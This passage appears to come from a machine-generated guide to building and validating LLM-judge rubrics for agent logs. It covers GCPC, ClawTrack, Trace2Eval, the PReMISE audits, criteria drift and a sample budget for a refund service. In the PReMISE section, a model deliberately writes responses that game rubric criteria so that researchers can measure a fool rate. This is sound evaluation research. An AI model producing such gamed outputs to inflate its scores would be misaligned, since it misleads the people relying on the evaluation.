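| The agent uses at most three messages | A model's suggestion | People find it irrelevant, or it penalises good conversations |

Without this record, an automatic rule like those in RuHarness could retire the first criterion just because no agent had broken it. Roy and colleagues make a similar distinction. They designed their method for criteria that reflect people's preferences, not for safety rules that should override those preferences.

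### People write the rules and a model fills them in

Qin and colleagues call their method GCPC (short for Grounded Checklist Partial Credit). It keeps human writing to a minimum, since people set only the general rules. The judge answers yes, no or "abstain", and the score is

score = number of yes verdicts / (number of yes verdicts + number of no verdicts).

The researchers checked whether successful runs scored higher than failed ones. GCPC's AUC was 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same judge gave one overall grade. When both methods were compared on the same runs, the gain was 0.056 rather than 0.070, probably because each AUC includes all the runs that its method could score. The 95% interval for the gain is −0.002 to 0.118, so GCPC is probably better, but a tie is still possible. A fixed list of five general questions had an AUC of 0.613, no better than the overall grade.

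Five annotators also read 96 runs from 12 tasks. When they preferred one run to another, GCPC's scores agreed with them 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the overall grade and 69% for TICK. TICK is a published method in which a model writes a checklist from the instruction without GCPC's rules, so those rules may add only a little to an ordinary task-generated checklist.

The annotators agreed only moderately on how much progress each run had made (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.466, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On average, they gave successful runs 8.9 out of 10 and failed runs 7.9. So people who saw only the log had trouble recognising failure, and the refund company should also give its reviewers the order database.

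Abstaining keeps missing evidence from counting as failure. When Qin and colleagues counted every abstention as a "no", the gap between the average scores of successful and failed runs grew from 0.338 to 0.445. They rejected this apparent improvement because it came from treating missing evidence as evidence of failure. Both figures include credit for the official test result.

A high abstention rate can be a sign that the logs lack the evidence needed to judge the criteria. On SWE-bench, the judge abstained on 42% of the criteria, and in 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs got the same score. In one pair, both runs met all three criteria drawn from the task description, and only the official tests showed the difference. Rewording the criteria would not have helped, because the logs lacked the evidence.

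### Forty expert rubrics and 12,541 items

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 320 agent tasks in eight fields, including finance, law and retail. Experts wrote complete rubrics for 40 tasks, five in each field, as examples. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the principles behind these rubrics and used them to write rubrics for the other tasks. A program checked that each rubric was complete and that its score levels were in order, and people then revised or rejected poor items.

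The result was 12,541 items, about 39 per task. Most are examples of behaviour rather than separate yes-or-no criteria. Each rubric describes five levels of performance on four dimensions, with about two examples per level. In a task about reconciling sales records, an agent gets the highest marks for verification if it checks that the matches and exceptions add up to the total number of transactions, and the lowest if it presents impossible totals as correct.

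The judge scores every step of a run:

step score = goal × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification).

In one run, the agent opened an irrelevant web page. That step scored 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.066, although the final answer was right.

Three people scored 50 steps with the same rubrics as the judge. The judge's agreement (kappa) with their average was 0.851, and the people's agreement with one another was 0.874. The appendix attributes the second figure to these three people, but the main text attributes it to the experts who wrote the rubrics. Both figures are high, but they can't show whether the rubrics omitted anything important, because everyone used the same ones. A better check for omissions would be to have people comment on some runs before they see the rubric.

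Claude Opus 4.8 also served as the judge and was one of the agents under test, so the rubrics may favour its way of working. When Wu and colleagues replaced the judge with models from other companies, the scores remained similar (an average correlation of 0.81 between judges). However, every judge used rubrics based on the same model's work, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in the rubrics.

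### Eleven dimensions from people's stated reasons

Of these three methods, *Trace2Eval* comes closest to inducing criteria from feedback. It analysed the reasons people gave for preferring one program written by a coding agent over another. Of these explanations, 58.5% mentioned missing or incomplete functions, 33.8% mentioned whether the program ran, and 4.6% mentioned the effort of repairing it. Experts reviewed these concerns and confirmed 11 dimensions. They weighted them by importance, not by how often people mentioned them, so repair effort stayed on the list. A method with a frequency threshold might have dropped it.

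Two people then graded 56 programs from 0 to 2 on each dimension. A third read their grades and reasons, inspected the programs and settled the final grades. The table shows kappa after the researchers revised the judge's instructions to match these grades. The last column is the judge's average agreement with the first two graders.

| Dimension | Weight | Two people | Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
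| Does what the user asked | 22.5% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Runs | 20% | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Shows genuine data | 7.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Readable code | 7.5% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Handles errors | 10% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Efficient use of time and memory | 5% | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Effort needed for repairs | 5% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Architecture | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Interface | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Presentation of information | 5% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
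| Useful extra features | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The claim that the judge reached human-level agreement on several dimensions seems overstated. The judge came close to that level on architecture and genuine data but did much worse on the dimension with the most weight. Agreement between people was also low, although the researchers describe it as high. Kappa can be low when nearly all the grades are the same, which may explain the kappa of zero for readability, where every grade was within one point of the final grade.

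The judge did better on the simpler question of whether a program deserved more than 0 on a dimension. It agreed with the final grades 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the two people. That agreement is less impressive if most programs deserved more than 0. The researchers also seem to have measured agreement on the same programs they used to revise the judge's instructions, so the judge may agree less often on new programs.

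ClawTrack's much higher agreement probably owes something to its detailed, task-specific descriptions, but judging one step is also easier than judging a whole program.

The team running a refund service can write general rules for criteria once, as in GCPC, and have a model apply them separately to refunds, exchanges and delivery complaints. If the first results are vague, a few expert rubrics will probably guide the model better than more rules would. For tone and other matters the policy barely mentions, the reasons reviewers give are the best starting point.

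### Checking people first, then the judge

Two people should apply the draft list to the same logs independently before anyone measures the judge. If they disagree on a criterion, the judge's agreement with either of them means little. They should report both the percentage of matching verdicts and kappa, because two people who mark "met" almost every time will often agree even if they never identify the same failure.

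The next step is to compare the judge's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with each other. People's agreement with a settled grade is inflated if the person who settled it had seen their grades. In *Trace2Eval*, the two graders' average kappa was 0.54 against the settled grades but 0.34 against each other.

An expert should also read every criterion. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two conflicting values an agent favours. A model wrote the rubrics, and psychologists proofread each one and rewrote unsound items. Each task also has two example runs, one favouring each value, and its rubric describes observable behaviour for every score. The refund company could attach two short examples to each criterion, one that meets it and one that doesn't. If the expert can't write both, the criterion is probably too vague. Reading 20 criteria this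 way might take an afternoon, far less work than checking the rubrics for the 4,335 tasks in *Agent-ValueBench*.

The judge's verdicts must also depend on the evidence. Qin and colleagues took criteria that the judge had marked "yes", replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value, and ran the judge again. It changed its verdict to "no" in 73.5% of cases and abstained in another 4.6%, but still answered "yes" in the remaining 22%. In conversation A, the company could change the refund in the tool result from $61 to $38, leave the agent's message alone, and check that the judge now rejects the amount.

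The last check uses held-out logs, which should not have been used to write the list or to adjust the judge's instructions. They should come from a later period and preferably be reviewed by different people, because a list can fit the habits of the reviewers whose comments it was based on.

### PReMISE's four audits

Roy and colleagues check a list in four ways. They used pairs of chat responses, not agent logs, but most of the checks would work for both.

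- **Structure.** Three models vote on whether each criterion covers one behaviour, is consistent, can be decided from the record, describes high and low scores concretely, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability.** Different judges apply the list, one judge applies it several times, and a model rewords the criteria to see whether the scores change.
- **Preference fit.** The researchers test how well a judge with the list predicts people's choices on held-out pairs.
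- **Resistance to gaming.** One model writes responses meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. Another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether they do. The "fool rate" is the share of attempts that succeed.

Roy and colleagues give the example of a company that allows 30 days to return electronics. If a fluent answer invents a 60-day limit, a judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers might still give it a high score.

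The table shows some of their results. Structure is how many of the five requirements a criterion meets on average, and agreement between judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| List | Structure | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.4 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.9 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| AgentEval | 3.4 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
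| PReMISE, first version | 4.2 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected for preference fit | 3.8 | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, reworded against gaming | 4.4 | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

No list was best at everything. Judges agreed fairly well when using the criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI, but those criteria were the easiest to game, so agreement between judges doesn't show that a list is safe to use. Auto-Rubric was the hardest to game, perhaps partly because its criteria applied to so few prompts, only 3% on average in the one dataset where the researchers measured this.

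AgentEval generates its criteria from a task description, without preference data, yet it predicted people's choices about as well as the best induced lists. This is another reason to try a simple list of this kind before running a large induction.

The last two rows show separate repairs. To improve preference fit, Roy and colleagues dropped criteria that often distinguished two responses but didn't consistently favour the one people chose. Length is a typical example, because people may choose the longer response only half the time. To make gaming harder, they had a model add conditions, such as a maximum score for an answer with a particular fault. They kept a change only if it lowered the fool rate without making judges less consistent on development data. Each repair mainly improved the measure it targeted, so a company should repeat all the checks after a revision, not only the one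 that prompted it.

The fool rates are approximate, because when the checking model classified a response as defeating a criterion's purpose, a majority of human annotators agreed in only 73% of cases. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the list selected for preference fit did worse than no list. Any test of a list should therefore also run the same judge without a list.

### Criteria change while people grade

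People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changes those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They watched nine professionals use EvalGen to write checks for a model that picked out well-known people and other entities from tweets. As the participants graded more outputs, they added criteria, redefined existing ones and sometimes changed earlier grades.

Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that were not in the model's instructions. But grading first did not prevent later changes. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The study had only nine people, each with up to 40 minutes to use the tool, so it shows that drift happens but not how large it usually is.

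Drift weakens the case for treating any human list as a fixed standard. RubricBench's annotators wrote their lists without seeing the answers, so the answers couldn't influence them. But the same people might have added or dropped criteria after reading 20 answers, which could have changed the rubric recall of another list scored against theirs. This problem affects RubricBench's accuracy figures less, because they rest on people's choices between answers.

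Not every change to a criterion is an improvement. A reviewer who has seen the agent guess the order 30 times may start to accept guessing. The company should therefore let reviewers redefine a criterion about clear explanations, but change one about identity checks only when the policy changes.

To test for drift, reviewers can grade their first 20 logs again at the end, without seeing their earlier verdicts. If many verdicts on one criterion change, its definition has probably shifted, and the reviewers should agree on the wording and regrade the affected logs. The company should then give the list a version number and leave it unchanged until the held-out test is over. If it revises the list after seeing the results, the same logs can no longer serve as an independent test.

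### A budget of 300 logs

Suppose the refund company draws 300 logs at random. Commenting on a log takes five minutes, and applying the full list to it takes ten. For each of ten serious rules, the staff also write two short logs, one that breaks the rule and one that almost breaks it.

| Purpose | Logs | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 100 | One person comments on each log | 8 |
| Trial and revision | 50 | Two people apply the list | 17 |
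| Held-out test | 150 | One person applies the list to all, a second to 50 of them | 33 |
| Serious rules | 20 written logs | 15 minutes to write each | 5 |
| Total | 320 | | 63 |

These hours don't include writing the policy criteria, merging the lists or settling disagreements. Induction uses 100 logs, slightly more than the 80 ratings at which AutoMetrics stopped improving. If reviewers notice every fault, a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations has a 96% chance of being found in at least two of these logs, but one that occurs in 1% has only a 26% chance. The written logs are therefore needed for rare, serious faults.

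The 150 test logs give a reasonable estimate of overall accuracy. If the judge's pass-or-fail verdict matches the reviewer's on 85% of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The sample is also just large enough to compare two lists, since detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy takes about 145 logs when the lists produce different verdicts on a fifth of them.

Individual criteria are harder to test. If a tool call fails in one conversation out of ten, the company will have only about 15 test logs for checking how the judge applies the criterion on failed calls. If the judge gets 12 of them right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. If the company selects 50 logs with failed calls and the judge gets 40 right, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. The company should report these extra logs separately, since including them would distort the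 overall accuracy.

For the next version of the list, the company can use the 150 old test logs to induce and revise items, and draw 150 new logs for the test.
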